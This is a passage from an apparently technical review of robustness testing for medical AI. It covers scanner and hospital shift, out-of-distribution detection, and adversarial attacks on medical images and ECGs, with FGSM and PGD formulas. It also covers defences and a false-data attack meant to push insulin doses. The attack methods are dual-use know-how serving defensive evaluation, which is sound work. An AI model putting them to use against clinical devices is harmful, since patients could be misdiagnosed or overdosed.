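Loss = [w₁(D₀ − D₁) + … + w₅(D₀ − D₅)] ÷ (w₁ + … + w₅), where wₛ = (2/3)ˢ

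The weights make the mildest level count about five times as much as the most severe, since extreme disturbances are rarer in practice.

Boone and colleagues first tested a U-Net, the most common type of network for outlining. Its average loss over all disturbances was 0.13 for the hippocampus and the ventricles and 0.19 for the lesions. Stretching the image caused a loss of at most 0.04, while noise caused losses of between 0.38 and 0.52. Dice scores at least halved between the first noise level and the second. On one example slice, the network marked no lesions in heavy noise, although a trained reader could still outline them at noise level five.

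Ghosting sometimes made the network mistake a faint copy of the skull for a lesion. Boone and colleagues point out that missed lesions produce an unusually low volume, which someone may notice, but false lesions can add up to a believable volume. Someone then has to look at the image to catch the mistake.

The researchers also compared two U-Nets that differed only in the size of the blocks of scan they processed at once. On one patient's clean scan, they outlined the ventricles almost equally well, with Dice scores of 0.96 and 0.93. After simulated movement so mild that a person would hardly see it, the large-block version scored 0.88 and the small-block version 0.46, a gap that a test on the clean scan alone would not have revealed.

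Training on the disturbances cut the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus, but only from 0.18 to 0.08 for the lesions. In a separate experiment with noise, training protected the network only up to the strongest noise used in training.

Besides Dice, Boone and colleagues measured the distance between the edges of the two outlines. If a network outlines nothing, that distance is infinite, so they left those scans out of the average. A network could then improve its average distance by failing completely on the hardest scans. To keep this from misleading readers, they reported the empty results separately. In their comparison on the hippocampus, a U-Net outlined nothing in 7.4% of the test scans, and a newer transformer-based design outlined nothing in 0.3%.

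Small gains or losses in Dice score mean little, because the "correct" outline used for scoring is only an approximation. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark for brain tumours, notes that experts often disagree considerably about where a tumour ends.

### A hospital the model has never seen

The most direct way to test whether a model works at a new hospital is to use data from another hospital. The best-known public test of this kind uses Camelyon17, a set of microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, cuts the slides into small square patches, and the model predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Developers train the model on data from three hospitals, use a fourth to choose its settings, and test it on the fifth.

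The standard network in WILDS classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals correctly, but only 70.3% from the fifth hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also tried three training methods meant to help a model stay accurate in new settings, but all three scored lower than ordinary training on the fifth hospital's patches, between 59.5% and 68.4%.

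That loss of 23 points is probably not typical, because the WILDS researchers picked datasets that showed large drops and left out others that didn't. They also warn that the fifth hospital's slides may be harder to read, in which case some of the gap would remain even for a model trained there. The test set is also smaller than its 85,054 patches suggest, since *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that they come from only ten slides.

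Ordinary networks still have this problem in 2026. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports on a standard network that scored 96.6% at the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two. Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks, do much better. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) tested eight of them on Camelyon17 by training a simple classifier on the output of each unchanged model. He trained on one hospital and tested on another, for all 20 possible pairs. Average AUC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model.

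An AUC of 0.996 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 70.3%, so the difference doesn't show that the problem is solved. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, the score above which the device reports a tumour, and AUC doesn't. If a new stain raises every patch's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but a device with a fixed cut-off will start reporting tumours in healthy tissue. The test design also differs. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) uses the official WILDS hospitals but states that its results are not a standard leaderboard entry because it uses a pretrained pathology model.

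Koyun also checked calibration, meaning whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error depended more on which hospital supplied the test images than on which supplied the training images. A common correction, adjusted at the training hospital, made calibration at the new hospital worse in 16% of cases. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a confidence score means the same thing at every hospital, even for a model that ranks patches very well.

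### Why a simulated scanner can mislead

A simulated disturbance isolates one cause, but several things can change at once between real hospitals. In Camelyon17, three hospitals use the same scanner and the other two each use a different one, and the stains and patients also differ. Adding up the performance losses from separate simulations may therefore not predict the loss at a new site.

Such a forecast is doubtful for several reasons. Boone and colleagues wanted severity levels that matched the variation between real sites, but they found too few measurements of it and set the levels by eye from their own experience. Their level five may be more or less severe than the worst images a given hospital produces. MedMNIST-C also applies its disturbances one at a time, while a new scanner can change contrast, sharpness and noise together. And developers can simulate only the differences they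 have thought of. The gap between 9.2 and 4.0 points in MedMNIST-C gives a rough idea of how much less protection a model has against an unfamiliar disturbance.

Tests on real data can also show that a model works well at one new site and badly at another. In 2019, *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* reported that a model did well on scans made in a similar way to its training scans, but substantially worse on groups of clinical patients whose scans had visibly different contrast between tissues. If the researchers had tested only one outside group, they could have concluded either that the model worked well on new data or that it worked badly. They recommend testing on several outside groups.

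The cleanest way to test a scanner's effect on a model is to scan the same tissue on different machines, so that only the machine changes. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), researchers at Lunit used data from several scanners and found that foundation models gave different results depending on the scanner. Simulation helps testers find which kinds of change hurt a model, but they need scans from a new hospital or its equipment to estimate how much worse the model will perform there.

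### When a good average hides a group of patients

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure, even when a program is tested on real data from a new hospital. Suppose a program reads scans from 1,000 people and is right for 855 of the 900 in a majority group (95%) and 60 of the 100 in a minority group (60%). Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. The manufacturer then releases an update that is right for 873 people in the majority group but only 50 in the minority group. Overall accuracy rises to 92.3%, even though accuracy for the minority group has fallen to 50%, no better than a coin toss.

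Testers can avoid this by reporting the accuracy for the worst group, or the gap between the best and worst groups. WILDS reports worst-group accuracy for datasets in which every group appears in the training data but some are rare. In its starkest example, which is not medical, a program that detects abusive online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but only 56.0% of the time for its worst group, with comments grouped by the identities they mention. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised that group's accuracy to 70.0%. The same method did not help on Camelyon17, where the test hospital was absent from the training data, so the method could not concentrate on it.

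A worst-group score is uncertain when the group is small, and testers can't calculate it if nobody recorded who belongs to which group. Age and sex are usually on file, but the device may perform worst on people with a hip implant or a rare body shape. Testers can reduce these problems by deciding beforehand which groups have a medical reason to differ and collecting enough cases from each.

### Deriving tests from what is likely to go wrong

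Developers of medical foundation models have run few of these tests. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined over 50 such models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, reported for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence of robustness if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Developers had tested 9.8% of the models (about five) on data from outside sites, 5.9% (about three) on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% (about two) on synthetic data.

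A model that can answer almost any question can't be tested under every condition, so Xian and colleagues propose that developers list priority scenarios for each task. Each scenario pairs something likely to worsen the model's performance with the aspect of performance that needs protection. The list covers only changes likely to occur in use, unlike an adversarial test with a perturbation budget.

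They give two invented examples. The list for a program that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scans from the four largest scanner manufacturers, differences in contrast and resolution, common image faults, the order in which signs of disease appear, typing errors in the request, and images that aren't MRI scans. The list for a pharmacy chatbot includes dose limits, drug interactions, incomplete patient information and requests for drugs that don't exist. For some items, the right response is to refuse.

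The proposal would make tests easier to compare with a device's intended use, and a hospital could see if nobody had tested the device on its brand of scanner. But the example lists contain no pass marks. To turn "scans from four manufacturers" into a test, someone must still decide how many scans to use from each and the lowest acceptable score. A list of foreseeable problems will also miss unforeseen ones, so some broader tests are worth keeping.

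### Recognising an input that doesn't belong

A device can check whether an image resembles its training data and, if it doesn't, warn the user or refuse to analyze the image. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is meant to stop a confident answer from reaching a clinician when the model has no basis for one, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

To test a detector, researchers mix normal scans with scans that shouldn't be there. *Improving Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes a realistic test set for a program that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on one type of MRI image. The researchers gave the program the wrong type of MRI image from the same patients, as if someone had selected the wrong file. They also used scans of brain tumours, which the program had not been trained on, and scans that had not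 gone through the usual step of removing the skull from the image. Finally, they added 81 multiple sclerosis scans from two outside datasets.

The last group is the hardest to judge because the model might read those scans well even though they are unusual. A test should therefore record both whether the detector raised an alarm and whether the model was wrong. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) takes this approach on Camelyon17, combining signs of change in the images with signs in the model's output.

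How well a method detects unusual scans depends heavily on how much they differ from the training data. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) tests a method that measures how far a scan lies from that data. The method separated familiar from unfamiliar datasets in every case on MRI scans of the hippocampus and the prostate, but chest CT was much harder. The researchers think this is because MRI scans vary so much between datasets in brightness and field of view. The perfect MRI score may therefore show only that those datasets were easy to tell apart.

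False alarms matter as much as detections. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans in a week and 20 are unsuitable. A detector that catches 18 of those but also flags 5% of the good scans would give staff 67 warnings, 49 of them false. If staff learn to click past the warnings, the detector will not protect patients.

Manufacturers can also watch for a gradual decline in a model's performance after release, when nobody has correct outlines for the new scans. *MID* (2026) compares a whole batch of scans and the model's outlines with a reference set of clean scans and expert outlines. The paper tests this measure on prostate MRI with simulated ghosting, noise and movement of the kinds used in ROOD-MRI. Because the measure applies to batches, it might alert a hospital that this month's outlines have got worse, but a clinician would still have to find the patients whose outlines are wrong.

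## Tests with images and heart signals altered to fool the model

In an adversarial test, the tester sets a limit on how much an input can change, called a perturbation budget, and searches within it for the change that pushes the model furthest towards a wrong answer. A corruption benchmark instead uses a fixed list of disturbances, which aren't chosen to do the most damage to a particular scan. Most adversarial tests in medicine use images or electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), because a tester can change every pixel or voltage slightly without altering what a clinician would see.

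### Searching for the worst input

The search needs a measure of how wrong the model is. Testers use the loss, L, which developers try to reduce during training. It is small when the model gives the correct answer, y, a high probability, and large when it doesn't. If f is the model, x the input and δ the change, the tester's task is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε applies to each pixel separately. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a limit of 0.02 lets the attacker make any pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps from black to white in an ordinary digital photograph. Researchers often give the limit in these steps, so 4/255 means four steps, or about 0.016.

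The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the whole change at once. It uses the gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets lighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

A simple model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a program multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts the score to a probability of disease, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. For one patient the score is 1, which gives a probability of 73%. To lower the score, an attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Together, these changes lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,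 from 1 to −1, and the probability falls to 27%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets lighter or darker, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much, and the probability moves by less than half a percentage point. Good results on noisy scans are therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attack.

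In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the direction that looked best at the start may not be best after a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

The clip operation moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes PGD as the most common method for attacks with a limit on each value. Testers typically run 10 to 100 steps.

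### Attacks without the model's parameters

FGSM and PGD are white-box methods because calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attacker who can only submit images can use other methods, such as Square Attack, which changes square blocks at random positions and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the right answer. This may take many queries.

Some researchers have tested attacks that change only one pixel. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that such attacks can work on nearly every type of medical image. In a test cited by *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, a one-pixel attack cut accuracy by only 2–3%, while FGSM cut it by 36%. These findings are compatible because nearly every type of image can include some vulnerable ones, even if there were few in that test.

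In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, uses a white-box method to alter images so that they fool it, and submits those images to the real device. The attacker doesn't need to query the device beforehand. The attack works if the two models make similar mistakes, so the result depends heavily on how well the attacker guessed the design and training data of the device's model.

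An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous picture the attacker places over part of an image. The attacker optimises it over many images, positions, sizes and rotations to find the pattern that maximises the average probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. The patch should then work on images the attacker has never seen. Since the patch is visible, the per-pixel budget doesn't apply, and a report should give the patch's size instead.

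### When a weak attack makes a model look safe

A model may withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack was poor. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) give an example in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, in the journal *Sensors*. They studied programs that detect malaria parasites in pictures of blood cells and might run on a phone attached to a microscope. Their main model was Swin-Tiny, a transformer, which is a type of network that compares parts of an image with one another. To fit it on a small device, they stored many of its numbers as 8-bit integers, which cut its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and kept accuracy at about 98%.

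In the FGSM tests, the compressed model kept an accuracy of 68%, while the original fell to 15%. This seemed to confirm the researchers' expectation that compression would protect the model, but the compressed model got every image wrong when they attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 0.03.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the misleading first result to gradient masking, in which a feature of the model makes it hard for an attacker to find which way to change the input but doesn't remove the weakness. Rounding to whole numbers can do this, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But this explanation doesn't quite fit their published procedure, which takes the gradients from the uncompressed model, where this rounding doesn't occur. The 68% may only mean that a one-step change made for the original model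 transferred poorly to the compressed one. Under either explanation, a manufacturer that tested only with FGSM would have reported a defence that did not exist.

AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, makes this mistake less likely. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes, two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need a gradient, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it. A model gets credit for an image only if none of the four attacks changes its answer. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust image models.

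A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness in an unusual defence. In an adaptive test, the testers study the defence and design an attack to get round it. If the model rounds its numbers, they can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the device adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many draws. If a detector screens the images, they can search for a change that fools both the detector and the model. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who call for adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack ran until it stopped improving.

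Readers can check a test report for some signs of a faulty attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack should never be higher than accuracy on clean images. Raising the limit on how much each pixel may change should never make the attack succeed less often, because every change allowed under the lower limit is still allowed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so a model that still scores well was almost certainly tested with a broken attack.

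### Retina, chest and skin images

The best-known early tests on medical images appear in a 2018 preprint by Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. The researchers used public images and a standard network, ResNet-50, to build three programs: one to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The PGD attack had 20 steps and a budget of 0.02. For the black-box tests, they altered images to fool a separately trained network of the same design, then tried those images on the original programs.

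| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

Each program had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50% on a balanced set. An accuracy of 0% means that the attack reversed every answer. The control was a patch cut from the real image that the model had most confidently placed in the wrong class. It did far less damage than the optimised patch, so covering part of the picture can't explain most of the effect.

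The transfer results are probably better than most outsiders would achieve, because the attacker had picked the same network design as the target. Finlayson and colleagues argue that such a match is plausible, since most published medical image programs start from one of a few well-known networks. One possible attacker they describe is an insurer that alters mildly abnormal retinal photographs so that fewer patients qualify for surgery.

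The group brought the argument to a wider audience in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019). According to a note from a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, 2019), the article suggests that regulators assess resilience to such attacks when they review devices. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of the co-authors worked, acknowledged in 2019 that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

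### Altered heart traces that look physiological

ECGs posed an extra problem for attackers because PGD moves neighbouring readings up and down independently, which puts square-edged jumps into the trace that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues solved this in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) by making the search produce smooth changes. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

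Their method starts with a rough change, θ, and smooths it by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. It does this with five different widths, from 5 to 19 readings, and adds the average of the five results to the original trace:

x_adv = x + (1/5) · (θ smoothed with width 1 + … + θ smoothed with width 5)

PGD then adjusts θ rather than the trace itself, so it searches only for changes that still work after smoothing. Smoothing an attack after it was finished could remove the details that made it work.

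The target was a 13-layer network of a type that had won a 2017 competition for classifying short, single-lead recordings, similar to those from a smartwatch. It classified recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise. It was right about 88% of the time on the three classes other than noise. The goal of the white-box attack was to make the network classify atrial fibrillation as normal and to change every other label to any wrong one. The attack succeeded for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

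Two clinicians then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they thought 246.5 of the pairs showed the same type of rhythm, so the changes almost never altered the medical content. In a separate test, they tried to pick out the altered trace in each pair, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD but only 62% for the smoothed version.

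The altered traces also didn't need exact values to fool the network. Han and colleagues added random noise to one of them 1,000 times, smoothing it again each time, and the network misread all 1,000 versions. With noise added, the attack still worked on 87.6% of the recordings they had altered successfully. So a little interference between the sensor and the model might not stop such an attack.

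The researchers still assumed that an attacker had the model's parameters and could change the digital recording. They acknowledged that a hacker would find this difficult with a real device, according to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed ECG attacks for two kinds of attacker.

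The later *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) also aims for plausible traces, but argues that changes made directly to the raw signal often look physiologically implausible. It instead uses an encoder, a network that compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers. The attack alters those numbers, and a second network turns them back into a trace.

### Comparing networks on skin images

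These early papers established that ordinary networks fail. More recent studies ask whether some fail less, but two of them contain warning signs.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025), published in a general computing journal, compared five networks on 3,297 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Four were older designs, and the fifth, ConvNeXt, borrows some ideas from transformers. The researchers trained one version of each network normally and another on images attacked with a budget of 2/255, then tested both on 660 images attacked with a budget of 4/255.

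Ordinary training gave clean accuracies between 85% and 90%. Under the strongest attack, the four older networks fell to 0.3% or less and ConvNeXt to 12.7%. The versions trained on attacked images differed far more:

| Network, trained on attacked images | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
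| MobileNetV2 | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt's lead of almost 27 points over DenseNet121 is too large to be explained by the small test set. But three of the older networks did much better under FGSM than on clean images, which shouldn't happen if the attack is competent. EfficientNet-B2 scored 34 points higher under attack. These networks may have learned to recognise the pattern the attack leaves behind, which carries information about the correct answer because the attack uses that answer to calculate its changes. Whatever the cause, their training seems to have gone wrong, so the table is poor evidence that the older designs can't be defended.

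Neethunath and colleagues also describe the last test as AutoAttack, but their settings list only two of its four attacks, Square Attack and one version of PGD. Scores under the full AutoAttack could be lower. They trained each network once, so their results don't show how much the ranking would change with another run. The evidence supports only the conclusion that ConvNeXt is a reasonable candidate for further tests.

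### How well attacks transfer

The second study with warning signs, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It examines transfer, in which an attack built on one network is used against another. The study tested four convolutional networks, the older type that detects local patterns, and three transformers on tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, using seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. It transferred attacks only between networks of the same family, so the results don't show what happens when the attacker has a convolutional network and the device uses a transformer.

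The researchers report that transfer success averaged between 91% and 93% for every pair of transformers, and between 72% and 82% for pairs of convolutional networks. They conclude that success has little to do with the size of the change. When the maximum allowed change grew sixteenfold, the figure for convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

A simpler explanation is that the networks were wrong before anyone attacked them. All seven had learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers did not train them on the medical tasks. The reported attack success rate counts every image a network gets wrong after the attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. A network that guesses at random among nine types of tissue is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Of the seven attack methods, the one with the highest average black-box success (92.3%) combines the gradients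 of all the networks in a family, and that family appears to include the target network. These success rates therefore don't reliably measure how well attacks transfer from one network to another.

Hasan and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using models from different families. They altered images to fool MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network whose accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.03, and gave them to Swin-Tiny. The compressed Swin-Tiny was still right 81% of the time, even at a budget of 0.1. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar result for diabetic retinopathy. Images altered to fool one convolutional network cut another's accuracy by 45%, but cut the accuracy of a program that looks for individual lesions by only 0.6%.

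Together with the Finlayson results, this suggests that attacks transfer well between near-identical networks and much less well between different ones. But an unusual design doesn't make a model safe. Swin-Tiny fell to 0% once the attack used Swin-Tiny's own gradients, and an attacker might do better with several substitutes than Hasan and colleagues did with one.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

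Ma and colleagues started this debate with *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019). According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, Ma's team ran four attacks on five medical datasets and found that medical models could be fooled with smaller changes than models for everyday photographs. The team gave two reasons. Medical images are full of biological texture, which produces steep gradients over large areas. Developers also tend to use networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object, which may be far larger than needed for a medical task with two possible answers and may react sharply to small changes.

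More recent figures allow a rough comparison between models trained to resist attack, all tested with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), models for five medical datasets lost between 6 and 19 points of balanced accuracy. The loss was smallest for images of abdominal organs (73.7% to 67.9%) and largest for tissue slides (76.1% to 57.5%). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists 17 classifiers for everyday photographs. The 11 least robust lost between 21 and 37 points, and the best of those 11 fell from 75.0% to 53.6%.

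The comparison unfairly favors medical images, which look easier to protect on these numbers. The photograph models choose among 1,000 answers, many of them similar breeds or objects, while two of the medical tasks have only two. With 1,000 answers, an attacker has more wrong ones within reach of a small change to the image. A fair test would use the same network, image size and number of answers for both, and compare the smallest change that fools each model.

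Ma and colleagues' finding may well be right for ordinary models when the alterations are very small. With alterations of the size most testers use, ordinary models of both kinds fail almost completely, so the difference has little practical importance. But the newer figures are evidence against the stronger claim that something about medical images makes them impossible to defend.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medicine is vulnerable to these attacks for two reasons that don't depend on gradients. Hospitals take images from standard positions with standard lighting, so an attack doesn't have to work across changing views, as it would against a self-driving car. Experts disagree about borderline cases, so a model's wrong result on an altered borderline scan may be mistaken for an ordinary difference of opinion.

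### Whether the changes survive preprocessing

In most of these experiments, the researchers directly altered the numbers that went into the network. An attacker in a clinic would more likely alter a stored file, and the device would shrink, crop or compress the picture before the model received it.

Suppose a device shrinks a photograph from 1,792 to 224 pixels on each side, so that each new pixel is the average of 64 old ones. If an attacker changes each of the 64 by 0.02, making them lighter or darker at random, the average typically moves by only 0.0025, and most of the attack disappears. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can instead change all 64 in the same direction, which moves the average by the full 0.02. Rounding to 255 steps removes changes smaller than about 0.002, so it doesn't stop a change of 0.02.

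Preprocessing can therefore defeat an attacker who doesn't know about it, and so make a device look safer than it is. *CPR* (2025) points out that the smooth changes of Han and colleagues get through the obvious defence for ECGs, a filter that removes fast, jagged changes. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that programs that detect attacks or clean up images also give no guarantee when they fail to recognise the change.

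The most useful test of a finished device starts by altering the file where an attacker could reach it. For the retinal screening program and its old Windows computer, testers would alter the stored photograph. They should then run the altered file through every normal step, including the image quality check, and account for those steps when searching for changes that fool the model. None of the experiments here did this with a marketed device, so their success rates may not apply to one.

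Finlayson and colleagues also explain why an attacker might slightly alter a patient's image instead of replacing it with a healthy person's. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so a program could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and reject a replacement. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass this check. Digital signatures added inside the camera would expose both kinds of tampering, but not a patch stuck to the lens, because the camera would sign an image that already included the patch.

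### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. At each training step, the developers alter images to fool the current model, usually with PGD, and then adjust the model so that it gets those images right. Hasan and colleagues estimate that this takes five to ten times as much computing as ordinary training. The manufacturer needs the extra computing only during training, and the finished model runs no slower.

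These models usually do worse on ordinary images, which may also harm patients. In the skin study, ConvNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.7% to 82.3%, or about 55 more mistakes per 1,000 images, while its accuracy under the strongest attack rose from 12.7% to 73.8%. If every mistake matters equally, the defense reduces total mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 8% of all images, which almost no clinic is likely to face. A manufacturer could still decide that the defense is worthwhile if an attacker would target the patients a mistake would harm most, but it should publish the model's accuracy with and without attacks.

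Han and colleagues warn that training a model on known attacks may not protect it against a new method. For example, a model trained against small changes to every pixel may still be fooled by a patch.

### Proving that no small change will work

Some methods replace the search with a guarantee. In randomized smoothing, the device makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and gives the answer that the model returns most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. A formula that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues derived in 2019 gives the certified radius, the size of change below which the smoothed answer can't switch:

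R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) and Φ⁻¹(p₂) are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

This radius limits the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, but readers can easily mistake it for a limit on each pixel. In the linear example, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each produces a total change of √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, about six times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, a radius of 0.32 allows only 0.0032 per pixel, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary photograph. A certificate that looks strong can therefore fail to cover the attacks that testers normally run.

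The guarantee is also statistical, because the tester has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of copies. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.933. With the same noise, this bound limits the radius to about 0.375, however stable the model really is.

Hasan and colleagues calculate that using 100 copies would raise the time for one malaria image from 0.1 to about 10 seconds. That might be tolerable for a single blood sample, although they consider it too slow for rapid screening. *CPR* rules out the method for live heart monitoring because of the delay. The noise can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so the manufacturer should report the accuracy of the smoothed version, which is the one patients would get.

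Formal methods prove a property of the network itself, without random sampling. A verification program starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget and calculates the resulting range at every later step. In the linear example, a change of up to ε per pixel moves the score by at most 100ε, so a score of 1 stays above zero for every permitted change as long as ε is below 0.01. In a deep network, the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer until they are too broad to show whether the answer could change. The program may then prove that the answer is stable, find an input that changes it, or reach no decision. A report should count the undecided images separately.

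ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It mainly helps a test plan by requiring the manufacturer to state which property it wants to prove, such as an unchanged diagnosis, and for exactly which inputs. The standard covers neural networks in general, so it doesn't specify which changes matter for a chest X-ray or an ECG. A manufacturer could prove that no brightness change below 0.002 alters a diagnosis, yet a patch added to the image could still fool the device.

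## False data from connected devices and image archives

False data injection can cause harm no matter how accurate the model is, for example when an archive supplies a scan with an added tumour. Adversarial training and formal proofs offer little protection because they deal with changes that should not affect the answer, such as slightly darker pixels. A glucose model, however, should respond differently to readings of 240 and 90 mg/dL. Testers therefore have to examine every step from the sensor or scanner to the treatment.

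### A glucose reading on its way to the pump

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues tested such an attack on a system for people with type 1 diabetes, who need to take insulin. A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it by Bluetooth to an app on the patient's phone. The app passes it to a cloud server, where a model combines it with recent meals and insulin doses to predict the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system calculates a dose from this prediction, and the app either displays the dose or sends it straight to an insulin pump.

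The researchers assumed that the pump and the cloud server were secure. In their scenario, the attacker could alter the monitor's readings and could read but not change the other data on the phone. The attacker wanted the model to predict high glucose for a patient whose level was normal or low, so that the system would recommend insulin the patient didn't need.

The researchers altered recorded readings on a computer instead of breaking into a Bluetooth link. They assumed the break-in had succeeded, because earlier research had described ways to do it. Their results show what could happen after a break-in, but not how likely one is. They knew of no real attack on a glucose management system.

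### Readings pushed above 125 or 180

The researchers wanted to study the app Dreamed Advisor Pro, but its algorithm is secret, so they used a public neural network that reads a series of measurements in order. The patient data came from the public dataset OhioT1DM and covered eight weeks of readings from six people. Six versions of the model each learned from one person's data, and a seventh learned from the data of all six people.

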